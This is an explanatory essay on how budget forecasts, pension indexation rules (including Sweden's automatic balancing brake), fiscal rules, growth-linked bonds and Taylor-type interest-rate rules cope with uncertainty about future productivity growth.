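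The second column of the table is therefore a better guide to new borrowing than the first. At a 3% real interest rate, the debt shrinks only in a surge. The argument for borrowing in a slump when interest rates are zero does not apply for now. Public investment can still justify borrowing, but a project has to return more than about 3% after inflation, whereas in 2019 almost any positive return would have been enough.

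Mankiw now lists extraordinary growth as one of five possible ways out of the US debt problem, but considers it unlikely. Conversable Economist's *Only Five Ways to Address US Budget Deficits* (2025) explains that growth would have to jump to about 6–8% a year, which no rich country at the technological frontier has ever sustained. That may be slightly too strict, since 5% growth would also lower the debt ratio if interest rates didn't respond, but they probably would respond. Douglas Elmendorf, who also worked on the 1990s paper, now holds a similar view. Dynan and Elmendorf's *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path* (2025) judges current US policy "almost certainly unsustainable" even after allowing for uncertain projections, and lists protection against a long spell of weak growth as one benefit of acting early.

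### Two budgets and their growth forecasts

In the United Kingdom, a small change in the growth forecast can decide whether the government meets its borrowing target. The target requires taxes and other receipts to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. In March 2025, the government expected to meet it with £10 billion to spare. That forecast assumed trend productivity growth of about 1.25% a year, which the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* describes as a rough midpoint between faster growth before the 2008 crisis and slower growth after it.

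The official forecaster then lowered its assumption by 0.3 percentage points in November. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), this change alone could have reduced revenue in 2029–30 by around £16 billion, which was more than the entire margin.

In the event, expected revenue rose by £16 billion before any new tax measures. The forecaster had also raised its forecasts for inflation and pay, and it expected a larger share of national income to go to workers rather than companies. The UK taxes labour income at an effective rate of about 40% and profits at about 17%, so this shift added a lot to expected revenue. Expected spending rose by £22 billion because of welfare, debt interest and local councils. These changes cut the margin from £10 billion to £4 billion.

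The government responded with tax rises worth £26 billion in 2029–30 and £11 billion of extra spending, which left it with a margin of £22 billion. Some of the tax rise paid for new spending and some rebuilt the margin, so productivity does not explain all of it. The margin is still small compared with the Office for Budget Responsibility's typical error of £54 billion when forecasting borrowing four years ahead. The Office gives the government a 59% chance of meeting the target.

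The US administration's 2026 budget assumes real growth of about 3% a year, more than the 1.8% CBO forecasts. After ten years at the higher rate, the economy would be 12% larger than under CBO's forecast, and the government would collect roughly $1 trillion a year more. The forecasts differ partly because White House budgets assume that Congress will pass the president's proposals, while CBO assumes that the law stays as it is.

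Growth of 3% is possible, but it lies near the top of CBO's two-thirds range, which implies roughly a one in six chance of growth that high. If Congress passed tax cuts or spending increases that relied on 3% growth and growth came in at 1.8%, it would have to cover most of the missing $1 trillion a year by raising taxes, cutting spending or borrowing.

### Optimism in official forecasts

Governments have a reason to prefer high growth forecasts, which make a budget look balanced without tax rises or spending cuts. Jeffrey Frankel of Harvard University examined official forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) and found that, on average, governments predicted faster growth and healthier budgets than they got. The bias was larger three years ahead than one year ahead. It was also larger in booms, when governments that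 expected the boom to last saw no need to save.

Bad luck may explain some of this, because hardly anyone foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. But it is a poor explanation for Frankel's finding that forecasts were more optimistic in euro countries, which had to keep their deficits below a legal limit, than elsewhere. A finance minister who needs to show a deficit under the limit can cut spending or raise the growth forecast, and raising the forecast is much easier.

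An independent forecaster removes this temptation but can still be wrong, as the long series of British downgrades shows. CBO's record is more balanced. Auerbach found that, excluding the effects of new laws, deficits between 2005 and 2014 were smaller than CBO had predicted, by about 1% of potential GDP on average.

New laws did far more damage. In January 1998, CBO expected a surplus of $138 billion for 2008. The economy then turned out better for the budget than expected, by $505 billion, but Congress passed tax cuts and spending increases that cost $1,101 billion, leaving a deficit of $458 billion. Correcting a growth forecast for optimism would not have prevented this deficit, because the new laws cost more than twice the unexpected gain.

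### The cost of ignoring forecasts

A ministry that ignores growth forecasts and leaves taxes and spending alone is still relying on growth to be fast enough to pay for its plans. Assuming that the recent past will continue is itself a simple forecast. If the Office for Budget Responsibility had replaced its 1.3% growth assumption with the 2010s rate of half a percent a year, the revenue loss would have been around £43 billion a year, scaled up from its estimate for the smaller downgrade. A chancellor who raised taxes by that much would have done so needlessly if growth had recovered.

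Needless austerity can also slow growth. Blanchard and Daniel Leigh found in 2013 that the European countries that planned the largest deficit cuts after the financial crisis tended to grow less than forecasters had expected, which suggested that the forecasters had underestimated the harm. The debt ratio may not fall at first. Suppose a government with debt of 101% of GDP cuts its deficit by 1% of GDP, and this lowers output by 1%. The smaller economy and the lost tax revenue together add about 1.2 points to the debt ratio, slightly more than the cut removes. If output falls by only 0.5%, the cut lowers the ratio by 0.4 points.

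The harm was unusually large in those years because central banks had little room to cut interest rates. They have more room today, so deficit cuts should reduce output less. But cuts to research or infrastructure could reduce growth for decades, whatever the central bank does.

A government can also save without taking much money out of the economy now. Auerbach counts credible promises of future tax rises or benefit cuts as saving, and gives the US retirement age as an example. In 1983 Congress voted to raise it from 65 to 67 over 22 years, starting in 2000. Workers had time to adjust, and the government did not have to cut anyone's pension during the recovery of the 1980s. But a later Congress can break such promises. In 1988, for example, Congress passed a law expanding Medicare, then repealed it little more than a year later, before much of it had taken effect.

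## Writing tax, pension and debt rules that adjust to actual growth

A fixed timetable, like the one Congress wrote for the retirement age in 1983, still depends on a forecast because it runs as planned whatever the economy does. A legislature can instead tie a tax, pension or debt payment to an annual statistic, so that the amount adjusts to actual growth. About two-thirds of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have pension rules of this kind that go beyond ordinary adjustment for prices or wages, according to a review by De Tavernier and Boulhol. Choosing the statistic is difficult, and a rule tied to the wrong one can move pensions or taxes in the wrong direction.

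### Prices or wages

Indexation means tying a payment or tax threshold to a measured quantity such as prices, wages or GDP. US Social Security uses wages until a worker reaches retirement and prices afterwards. To calculate a worker's first pension, officials scale up past earnings by the growth in average wages up to the year the worker turned 60 (Huston, Davies and Breslauer 2021, *Social Security*), then average the 35 highest-earning years. Average wages rose from $32,155 in 2000 to $41,674 in 2010, so for someone who turned 60 in 2010, earnings of $20,000 in 2000 count as about $25,900. The pension formula then replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones. Its percentages are fixed, but the dollar thresholds between them also rise with average wages (Social Security Administration, *Automatic Determinations*).

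Some reformers would save money by tying first pensions to prices as well. Suppose that first pensions replace 40% of the average wage today and that real wages grow as fast as GDP. Under the present wage-based formula, they would still replace 40% in 30 years on every growth path. If they rose only with prices, they would replace 30% on the stagnation path and 9% on the surge path. The reform would cut new pensions by 26% if the country was short of money, and by 77% if it was more than four times as rich as today. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024) raises the same problem, noting that under some versions of the reform the cuts could keep growing even while the programme's finances improved. Low earners would generally lose the largest part of their replacement rate.

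Growth affects tax thresholds in a similar way. If a top tax rate starts at four times the average wage today and the threshold rises only with prices, the threshold would fall to about three times the average wage after 30 years of stagnation. After 30 years of rapid growth, the average worker would pay the top rate. Few legislators would choose either result, and tying the threshold to wages would prevent both.

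An automatic adjustment can go wrong if its formula is badly designed, as Congress learned in the 1970s. Before 1972, it raised pensions by passing a new law each time, usually to increase the percentages in the pension formula. That year it made those increases automatic whenever prices rose by more than 3%. But the formula applied the percentages to wages, which also rise with inflation, so it counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. If prices and wages both rise by 10%, such a formula raises a future pension by 21%. Inflation then turned out much higher than Congress had expected, and projections showed that some workers' pensions could eventually exceed their pay. According to Huston and colleagues, Congress separated the two adjustments in 1977, which produced the present system.

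A legislature also has to decide how a pension changes after the first payment. The next table shows a pension's purchasing power and its ratio to the average wage over 20 years under four rules, with both set at 100 on the day of retirement.

| Yearly increase | Purchasing power, stagnation | Purchasing power, surge | Relative to wages, stagnation | Relative to wages, surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
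| Prices (United States) | 100 | 100 | 82 | 38 |
| 80% prices, 20% wages (Finland) | 104 | 122 | 85 | 46 |
| Wages minus 1.6 points (Sweden) | 89 | 193 | 73 | 73 |
| Wages | 122 | 265 | 100 | 100 |

The American rule protects pensioners from stagnation but gives them none of the gains from a surge, and it makes the cost of the system depend on growth. With three workers for each pensioner, starting pensions at 40% of the average wage and 20 years of retirement, it costs 12.2% of wages under stagnation and 8.7% in a surge. The Swedish rule costs 11.5% in both cases, so a legislature can set the contribution rate without knowing the growth rate.

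Social Security combines the American rule with a fixed payroll tax rate, so its finances depend on forecasts. The Social Security Administration projects that its reserves would last until 2048 on the trustees' favourable assumptions but only until 2032 on the unfavourable ones. In their 2026 report, the trustees assumed faster wage growth than they had a year earlier. The American Academy of Actuaries calculates that this leaves real wages about 2.6% higher after ten years than under the earlier assumption. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), the stronger economic assumptions improved the programme's projected balance.

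### Sweden's notional accounts

In 1994, Sweden's parliament agreed to replace a pension based on each worker's 15 best years with one that fixes the contribution rate and lets pensions adjust. According to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *The Swedish pension system in brief* (2026), the total contribution is 18.5% of pensionable income, with 16 points going to the income pension, the main part of the system, and 2.5 points to investment funds that workers choose.

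The state records each worker's income pension contributions in a personal account but spends the money on current pensions, so economists call the account notional. Each year the balance earns interest equal to the growth of average income. If average pay rises by 3%, a balance of 1,000,000 kronor becomes 1,030,000.

When a worker retires, the state turns the balance into a yearly pension by dividing it by a number based on life expectancy. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *How the National Pension System Works* gives the example of a 65-year-old with 3 million kronor and about 20 years to live. Dividing by 20 would give 150,000 kronor a year. But the state assumes that real incomes will grow by 1.6% a year and pays out the benefit of that growth from the start. This lowers the divisor to 17.07 and raises the first year's pension to about 175,700 kronor.

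The 1.6% looks like a forecast, but the system corrects for it every year:

new pension = old pension × (1 + growth of average income) / 1.016

If real incomes grow by the assumed 1.6% a year, pensions keep pace with prices. Pensions lose about 0.6% of their purchasing power each year if incomes grow by 1.0%, as on the stagnation path, and gain over 3% a year if incomes grow by 5%. An error in the 1.6% assumption therefore changes how a pension is spread over retirement, but it doesn't leave the state with a shortfall.

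Average income doesn't capture everything that matters to the system's finances. If the number of workers falls while average pay keeps rising, the accounts grow faster than the contributions that have to pay for them. Sweden deals with this through an automatic balancing mechanism, usually called the brake. Each year the Pensions Agency calculates

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer funds) / pension liabilities

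The contribution asset is one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and receiving it as a pension. A typical krona is paid in at age 45 and paid out at age 76, so the multiplier is about 31. The buffer funds hold reserves worth about 34% of Sweden's GDP. Pension liabilities are the balances in workers' accounts plus what the system expects to pay existing pensioners. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange rapport 2025* puts the contribution asset at 11,370 billion kronor at the end of 2025, the buffer funds at 2,234 billion and the liabilities at 11,859 billion, which gives a ratio of assets to liabilities of 1.147.

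If the ratio falls below 1, the state lowers both the interest on workers' accounts and the yearly increase in pensions until the system is back in balance. The Agency values assets and liabilities almost entirely from past data, so no official has to predict productivity. It expects both contributions and pensions to grow, but leaves out this future growth because it assumes that the two increases will roughly cancel out.

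For the same reason, faster or slower productivity growth hardly affects the ratio. A rise in pay increases contributions and liabilities by about the same proportion. The number of workers and the returns on the buffer funds matter more. In the most extreme AI scenario that Dynan and colleagues considered, the number of workers falls by 6%. A fall of that size in Swedish contributions would lower the ratio from 1.147 to about 1.09, while a fall of about 15% would be needed to activate the brake. Job losses would probably have a smaller effect at first, because the state pays contributions on unemployment benefits.

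Swedish pensions are tied to wages, so pensioners would fall behind along with workers if growth went mostly to owners of capital. A government could tie pensions to GDP instead, as Italy does with its own notional accounts, but it would then need funding that also grows with GDP. If workers' share of income fell from 55.5% to 40%, contributions from pay would cover only about 72% of the cost of pensions tied to GDP, and the rest would have to come from general revenue or taxes on capital.

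### When the brake came on

The 2008 financial crisis tested the system within a few years of its introduction. The buffer funds lost 21.3% that year, and the balance ratio fell to 0.9672. Because the calculation takes time, the brake first affected pensions in January 2010. By then the recession had slowed pay growth so much that the ordinary formula alone required a cut of 1.3%. The brake added 3.3 percentage points, so pensions fell by 4.6% after rising by 4.5% the year before.

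The five parties behind the pension reform began discussing how to soften the cut almost as soon as the Pensions Agency's predecessor published the ratio in March 2009. In October parliament changed the formula to use a three-year average of the buffer funds' value. *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* (Sundén, 2009) shows that this reduced the 2010 cut but pushed more of the adjustment into later years. Under the original rules, officials projected changes of −4.6%, −1.7% and +0.8% for 2010 to 2012, or −5.5% in total. Under the new rules, they projected −3.0%, −2.8% and −0.5%, or −6.2% in total. Several government agencies objected that the averaged ratio would measure the system's health less accurately.

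The government also cut taxes on pensions. This eased the loss for pensioners, but De Tavernier and Boulhol point out that it moved the cost to the general budget, which such systems are meant to avoid. About 43% of pensioners also received some of the guaranteed minimum pension, which rises when the income pension falls. Still, the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report and Sweden's Pensions in 2008* (2010) reported that many pensioners felt the cut, the first ever in nominal terms. The brake reduced pensions again in 2011 and 2014, according to the agency's *Three Scenarios for the Future of the National Pension System*.

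Barr and Diamond (2011) argued in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* that the brake treats pensioners worse than workers. In their example, the brake lowers the yearly increase by one percentage point for two years, and a catch-up period then raises it by one point for two years. A pension of 100 ends up at 114.3, the same as without the brake, but the pensioner never gets back the 4 units lost in the meantime. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor in an account and pays in 100 a year ends up with 1,672, compared with 1,668 without the brake, because the higher catch-up rate also applies to the new contributions.

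Barr and Diamond proposed applying the brake to only a fifth of pay growth when calculating existing pensions. Under 2010 conditions, pensions would then have lost 2.2% of their purchasing power instead of 4.8%. The system would take longer to recover, but pensioners have less chance than workers to make up a sudden loss. They also warned against treating slow pay growth and a low ratio as a coincidence when they occur together, since recessions tend to cause both.

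Since 2017 Sweden has used a milder version of the brake, which counts only a third of any shortfall in a given year. If the ratio is 0.99 and average income rises by 4%, pensions and accounts grow by 3.66%, before the usual deduction of 1.6 percentage points from the pension increase. The American economists Alan Auerbach and Ronald Lee had described a similar formula in 2009, which reduces the brake by a chosen fraction.

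The opposite problem appeared in the 2020s, when assets rose well above liabilities and the system had no rule for sharing the surplus. In 2026 parliament added such a rule, which Swedes call the gas. According to IPE, a pensions magazine, if the ratio of assets to liabilities exceeds 1.15, a third of the excess goes to pensioners and savers over three years and the rest stays in reserve. The rule applies from 2027, but that year's ratio is just below the threshold.

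Settergren (2019), in *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system*, describes the brake as an attempt to manage a conflict between financial stability and "social stability". Politicians have adjusted it several times in favour of social stability, but have kept the fixed contribution rate and the principle that pensions follow actual incomes. In all three scenarios of the official projections, the ratio stays above 1 for the next 75 years (European Pensions, *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*).

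### Budget rules and potential output

It is harder to write an automatic rule for a whole budget, because a government should usually run a larger deficit in a recession than in a boom. Many countries have tried to allow for this with a structural-balance rule, which limits the deficit after removing the estimated effect of the business cycle:

structural balance = actual balance − 0.5 × output gap

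All three quantities are percentages of GDP, and 0.5 is a typical value for how strongly the budget responds to the economy. If a country has a deficit of 2% and output is 2% below potential, its structural deficit is 1%. But if potential output turns out to be 2% lower than officials thought, there was no gap, and the structural deficit was 2%.

Errors of this size are common. In *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007* (2014), CBO put potential output for 2017 at 7.3% less than it had projected in 2007. Under the formula above, a government that had kept using the older figure could have run a deficit 3.7% of GDP larger than the rule intended. Legislators would have learned of part of the error before 2017, but probably only after committing some of the money. Spain had a budget surplus of about 2% of GDP in 2007, when official estimates put its output close to potential.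 Later estimates put its 2007 output well above potential, which meant that much of the revenue had come from a housing boom.

Switzerland's debt brake relies less on such estimates. Voters approved it in 2001 by a majority of about 85%, and it has applied to the federal budget since 2003. It sets a ceiling on spending for the coming year:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend GDP / expected GDP)

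Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs. If GDP is 1% below trend, it may spend 80.8 billion, and if GDP is 2% above trend, it may spend only about 78.4 billion. Officials estimate trend GDP by smoothing actual GDP, so a lasting change in growth enters the trend within a few years. They record any difference between the budget and the final result in a separate account. If the accumulated overspending exceeds 6% of annual spending, the government must bring it back below that level within three years.

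Swiss federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to about 97 billion in 2019. Parliament can approve extraordinary spending outside the spending ceiling, as it did during the pandemic, but later budgets must make up for it. Critics object partly that ministries regularly spend less than the ceiling allows, and the unspent money pays off debt even when investment might be worth more. Switzerland also started with low debt and strong public support, so its success doesn't show that the same rule would hold in the United States.

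An expenditure rule limits how fast government spending may grow. Applying it requires an estimate of potential output growth, but not of how far the economy is from potential today. A government that misjudges the current output gap by 2% would run a deficit 1% of GDP too large under a structural-balance rule, but the same mistake would not affect its deficit under an expenditure rule.

This advantage mostly disappears when the estimate of growth is wrong. If officials overestimate potential growth by half a percentage point a year for five years, in a country where public spending is 45% of GDP, an expenditure rule would allow excess spending of about 1.1% of GDP, and a structural-balance rule about 1.2%. An expenditure rule therefore only partly protects a government worried about stagnation, unless the rule ties the spending limit to average growth over recent years and corrects for past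 overspending.

The European Union's previous fiscal rules set targets for each country's structural balance, and disputes over output gaps were common. Under the rules revised in 2024, each government agrees a path for net spending, which excludes interest, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits and spending funded by new taxes. The path covers four or five years, though countries that promise reforms and investment can spread the adjustment over as many as seven. For countries with high debt, the path has to put debt on a plausible downward course.

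Officials still use potential output to calculate the spending path, but revisions to the estimate no longer change the target every year. The government doesn't have to cut spending to match a fall in revenue during a recession, and it can't spend the extra revenue from a boom without breaking the path. If a country's growth changes permanently, the limits may not reflect the change until its next plan.

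### Bonds that pay more when growth is fast

A government can also make its debt adjust to growth. On a growth-linked bond, the interest rate moves with GDP:

interest rate = base rate + (actual growth − reference growth)

Interest on linked bonds rises and falls with growth, so the gap between the two stays the same. The next table shows a country with debt of 100% of GDP, inflation of 2% and no primary deficit. Ordinary bonds pay 4% in every case. Linked bonds pay 4% if the economy follows the baseline path, more if growth is faster and less if it is slower.

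| Growth path | Interest on linked bonds | Debt after 30 years, ordinary bonds | Debt after 30 years, linked bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 3.2% | 134% of GDP | 106% of GDP |
| Baseline | 4.0% | 106% of GDP | 106% of GDP |
| Boom | 5.0% | 79% of GDP | 106% of GDP |
| Surge | 7.2% | 43% of GDP | 106% of GDP |

With linked bonds, the debt ratio ends up the same on every growth path. The country gives up a large fall in the ratio during a surge, when it could most easily afford the debt, but avoids a large rise during stagnation.

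The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of linked bonds, because ordinary debt also becomes cheaper after a while if market interest rates fall when growth slows. Linked bonds are most valuable to countries where investors instead demand higher interest from the government because its economy is weak.

In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller proposed markets in claims on national income. He and Mark Kamstra developed the idea in *The Case for Trills* (2009). A "trill" would pay its owner one-trillionth of a country's GDP every year, forever. A US trill would currently pay a little over $30 a year. Pension funds might want such an asset because the pensions they owe tend to grow with the economy. Policymakers could also use its price to estimate long-run growth, although they would have to separate expected growth from investors' attitude to risk.

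Olivier Blanchard, Paolo Mauro and Julien Acalin argued in *The Case for Growth-Indexed Bonds in Advanced Economies Today* (2016) that rich countries should issue bonds with payments linked to growth. These countries had come out of the financial crisis with high debt, and a long period of slow growth was one of the main ways that debt could become unmanageable. Growth-linked bonds would have made the worst outcomes less likely. No large rich country has made them part of its normal borrowing.

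### The warrants of Argentina, Greece and Ukraine

Governments have mostly tied debt to growth when they were already struggling to repay what they owed. Argentina, Greece and Ukraine each gave their creditors GDP warrants as part of a debt restructuring. A warrant pays a bonus if growth is fast, which makes the restructuring more attractive to creditors. Unlike a GDP-linked bond, it doesn't reduce what the government owes if growth is slow.

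Argentina issued its warrants in 2005. Holders received 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded a reference path, but only in years when growth also beat a reference rate. Investors at first thought the warrants were worth little. Argentina then recovered from its deep recession much faster than the reference path assumed and paid out roughly $10 billion over the following years.

The dispute was over the growth figure for 2013. Under the old statistical series, growth appeared to be close to 5%, well above the reference rate of about 3.2%. The government then switched to a new series, under which growth was about 3%, and paid nothing. Holders of the euro-denominated warrants sued in London, and in 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The judge had to decide what the contract required when the statistical base changed, which clearer drafting could have settled in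 advance.

Greece's warrants, issued in 2012, had the opposite fault. They could pay at most 1% of face value a year, and only if GDP in euros reached a level based on the recovery officials expected in 2012. From 2020 the required level was about €266 billion. Greek GDP in 2019 was less than €190 billion, so even years of decent growth produced no payment. In 2025, as GDP approached the threshold, Greece moved to buy the warrants back.

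Payments on Ukraine's 2015 warrants depended mainly on growth in a single year. Once GDP was above about $125 billion, holders received 15% of the value of growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of any growth above 4%. Payments had a ceiling until 2025 and none afterwards, so rapid growth after that could have been extremely expensive. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's GDP fell by almost 30% in 2022 and then grew by more than 5% in 2023. The economy was still about a quarter smaller than before the invasion, but the rebound triggered a payment of more than $600 million. Ukraine missed the payment in June 2025, and holders agreed to exchange the warrants for ordinary bonds at the end of that year.

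Better terms could have prevented most of these failures. If payments rise smoothly with the level of GDP, investors don't get a bonus for a rebound from a disaster, and a tenth of a point of growth doesn't decide whether a payment is due. A group of lawyers, investors and officials published a model contract in London in 2017 that ties both interest and principal to the level of nominal GDP, with no threshold.

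### Manipulated data and the price of insurance

A government whose debt payments depend on a statistic has a reason to manipulate it. Argentina's statistics office understated inflation for years after 2007, which reduced payments on inflation-linked bonds. Understating inflation also made real growth look faster, which probably increased payments on the growth-linked warrants. Politicians usually want to report high growth, but growth-linked debt gives them a reason not to exaggerate it. Honest revisions are also a problem, because statisticians may change a growth figure years after a payment was based on it. A contract can specify which published figure counts and what happens if the method changes.

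Rules based on forecasts are easier to influence than rules based on records. Canada's pension plan has a backstop that depends on a 75-year projection by its chief actuary. In 1998 the government dismissed the chief actuary, who reportedly claimed to have been pressured to change assumptions when the contribution rate fell just short of what the plan needed. De Tavernier and Boulhol use the case to argue for an independent forecaster and a published method. Sweden's balance ratio is safer from such pressure because it is based mostly on contributions that people have already paid.

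Investors will also want extra interest for bearing the risk of slow growth and for buying an unfamiliar bond that may be hard to sell. In the example above, an extra half a percentage point would raise the debt ratio after 30 years from 106% to about 122% on every path. Linked bonds would then beat ordinary ones only under stagnation, and with an extra 0.8 points they would have no advantage even there. A government could start with a small issue to find out how much extra interest investors demand before deciding whether the insurance is worth buying.

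### Rules under pressure

Governments can repeal or suspend automatic rules. Spain introduced a formula in 2013 that linked pension increases to the pension system's income and spending, with a minimum increase of 0.25% a year. Pensions rose by only the minimum every year from 2014 to 2017. Pensioners protested as prices rose faster, and parliament went back to raising pensions in line with prices. Slovakia linked its retirement age to life expectancy but abandoned the link after three years. Dutch workplace pension funds had to cut pensions if their assets stayed below 104.2% of liabilities, but the government suspended the requirement for funds above 90%.

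Budget rules have met similar resistance. Germany's constitution limits the federal structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, but in March 2025 parliament exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP and created a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. The EU also allowed its members to exceed their new spending paths to pay for defence, barely a year after the revised rules took effect.

Some of these changes don't count against automatic rules, because a legislature should be able to respond to a war and nobody writing a pension formula can foresee everything. De Tavernier and Boulhol argue that a rule affects politics even if it can be suspended, because a government that wants to spend more has to suspend it openly. They also found that rules tended not to survive if they passed by a narrow majority or steadily reduced the purchasing power of existing pensions. Both were true of Spain's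 formula. Sweden's had the support of five parties, and its largest cuts were temporary.

Frequent small adjustments are easier to defend than rare large ones. Italy planned to adjust its pension formula for rising life expectancy only every ten years, and the government postponed the first update, due in 2005, because the cut was so big. A ban on cutting pensions in money terms can also help if the system recovers the cost later. Germany used to do this by holding back increases after its formula called for a cut, but then suspended that correction. Without it, a fall in wages followed by a full recovery leaves pensions permanently higher than before, and repeated recessions would keep adding to the cost.

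If the actuary projects that Canada's pension plan won't be able to cover its costs, the federal and provincial governments can agree on any remedy. A preset adjustment takes effect only if they fail to agree. Because the process starts as soon as the actuary projects a shortfall, often decades before the money would run out, the adjustment can be small.

In the United States, Social Security can't borrow, so pensions would immediately fall by about 17% if its reserves ran out in 2034 as projected. Swedish politicians rewrote their pension rule within months to avoid a 4.6% cut, so it seems unlikely that Congress would allow one almost four times as large.

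## Choosing an interest-rate rule that does not depend on knowing potential output

A central bank can adjust to new conditions faster than a parliament. The US Federal Reserve, for example, normally decides on its interest rate eight times a year and needs no new law to change it. But the best-known formula for that decision uses potential output and r*, which the bank has to estimate and which both change when productivity growth changes. Economists have therefore looked for rules that still work when those estimates are wrong, or that don't use them.

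### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula that closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions over the preceding years. With an inflation target of 2%, it is

interest rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor set r*, the neutral real interest rate, at 2%. If inflation is 3%, one point above the 2% target, and output is 1% above potential, the central bank should set its rate at 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation, which slows spending and price increases.

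An error in the estimate of the neutral interest rate (r*) changes the rule's interest rate by the size of the error, and an error in the output gap changes it by half the size of the error. Fed Agenda's *Monetary Rules Report* accounts for uncertainty about r* by calculating each version of the rule with two different estimates of it.

Taylor meant the formula as a description, but economists came to use it as a standard for judging central banks. Galí's *Rethinking Monetary Policy Rules* (2026) shows that US policy has matched it much less closely since then, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. That doesn't prove the policy was bad, because a bank that correctly changes its rate whenever r* changes will seem to depart from the rule for no reason if an observer assumes r* is fixed.

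### What happens if growth changes and nobody notices

Suppose potential output has been growing by 3% a year and slows to 2%, and the central bank doesn't notice for four years. Actual output slows with it, so the true output gap is zero throughout. But the bank still assumes that potential output is growing by 3%, so it thinks output is falling further below potential by about one percentage point each year. If r* falls by one point along with growth, the bank also overestimates r* by one point.

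| Years since the slowdown | Output gap the bank sees | Effect on the rate | Effect of the error in r* | Total error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | −0.5 points | +1 point | 0.5 points too high |
| 2 | −2% | −1 point | +1 point | None |
| 3 | −3% | −1.5 points | +1 point | 0.5 points too low |
| 4 | −4% | −2 points | +1 point | 1 point too low |

The two errors partly cancel at first, but the error in potential output keeps growing for as long as the bank gets the growth rate wrong, while the error in r* stays at one percentage point.

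A rate that is too low raises spending and inflation. Inflation stops rising only when the bank's response to it offsets the error. If the bank kept estimating an output gap of −4% but had r* right, its rate would be 2 points too low at any given inflation rate. Because the rule adds half a point for each point of inflation above target, inflation would have to settle 4 points above target, at 6%. With errors in both the gap and r*, it would settle at 4%.

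If potential growth instead rises from 2% to 3% and actual output keeps pace, every sign in the table reverses. After four years the bank mistakenly estimates that output is 4% above potential and sets its rate one point too high. Inflation would eventually fall to zero, and until then people would be needlessly out of work. The error is much larger if growth jumps from the baseline path to the surge. After four years the bank would estimate a gap of 13% and set its rate 3.4 points too high, even though its r* estimate, which is 3.2 points too low, partly offsets the error.

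A central bank would notice a surge of that size within four years, but it could easily misread the early stages. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that AI affects both demand and supply. Companies that build data centres add to spending now, while the gain in productivity comes later and may be small. Strong output could therefore indicate overheating, higher potential output, or both.

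Some rules rely more heavily on the output gap than others. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (2026) compared two versions of the Taylor rule with a more gradual rule that puts less weight on the gap. In its forecast the Taylor rules closed the gap faster but led to higher inflation. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the gap is real. If the central bank has overestimated potential output, the higher inflation brings no lasting gain in output.

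### How large the errors have been

*Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) measured these errors and tested how well different rules perform despite them. It used unemployment instead of output. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation stays stable, and the unemployment gap is the difference between actual and natural unemployment. One point of unemployment corresponds to roughly two points of output.

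Economists can't agree on the natural rate even with hindsight. Eleven estimates for 1980, all made many years later, ranged from 6.2% to 9.8%, a difference equivalent to about 7% of output.

A central bank has to estimate the natural rate of unemployment and r* without later data. To measure the effect, Orphanides and Williams made each estimate twice, once with the data up to the date of the estimate and once with the data for the whole period. In their main method, the two estimates typically differed by 0.66 percentage points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.44 for r*. Errors in the natural rate of unemployment took more than three years, on average, to shrink by half. Orphanides and Williams regarded these figures as a minimum because they had assumed that the bank uses the right statistical model.

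### Testing rules with wrong estimates

They then built a small model of the US economy from data for 1969–2002. Inflation depends on past inflation, expected inflation and the unemployment gap. Unemployment depends on past unemployment, expected unemployment and the difference between the real interest rate and r*. The natural rates of interest and unemployment both drift at random, and the central bank estimates them with error. The people in the model understand how the economy works and know which rule the bank follows.

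The researchers ran the model with no errors, with errors of the size they had measured, and with errors two and three times as large, to allow for a bank that uses the wrong statistical model. They scored each rule by how much instability it left:

loss = 0.2 × variance of inflation + 0.8 × variance of the unemployment gap + 0.05 × variance of changes in the interest rate

These weights treat a point of inflation and a point of output as equally important. A lower loss is better.

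| Rule | No errors | Measured errors | Errors twice as large | Errors three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's original rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor-type rule designed for no errors | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Taylor-type rule designed for measured errors | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.76 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Preparing for errors raises a central bank's loss from 1.54 to 2.02 if its estimates turn out to be perfect, while trusting the estimates raises the loss from 2.56 to 11.11 if they turn out to have ordinary errors. The increase from overconfidence is therefore about 18 times as large as the increase from excessive doubt. Orphanides and Williams concluded that a bank unsure how wrong its estimates are should assume larger errors than its best guess suggests.

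Nearly all the damage from overconfidence comes through inflation. Under the rule designed on the assumption that the bank makes no errors, the standard deviation of inflation rises from 2 points to 7 once the bank makes ordinary errors, while that of the unemployment gap rises only from 0.6 to 0.7. This happens because the rule responds very strongly to the unemployment gap but only weakly to inflation. If the bank misjudges natural unemployment by one point, inflation eventually settles about 12 points from its target, compared with 2 points under Taylor's original rule.

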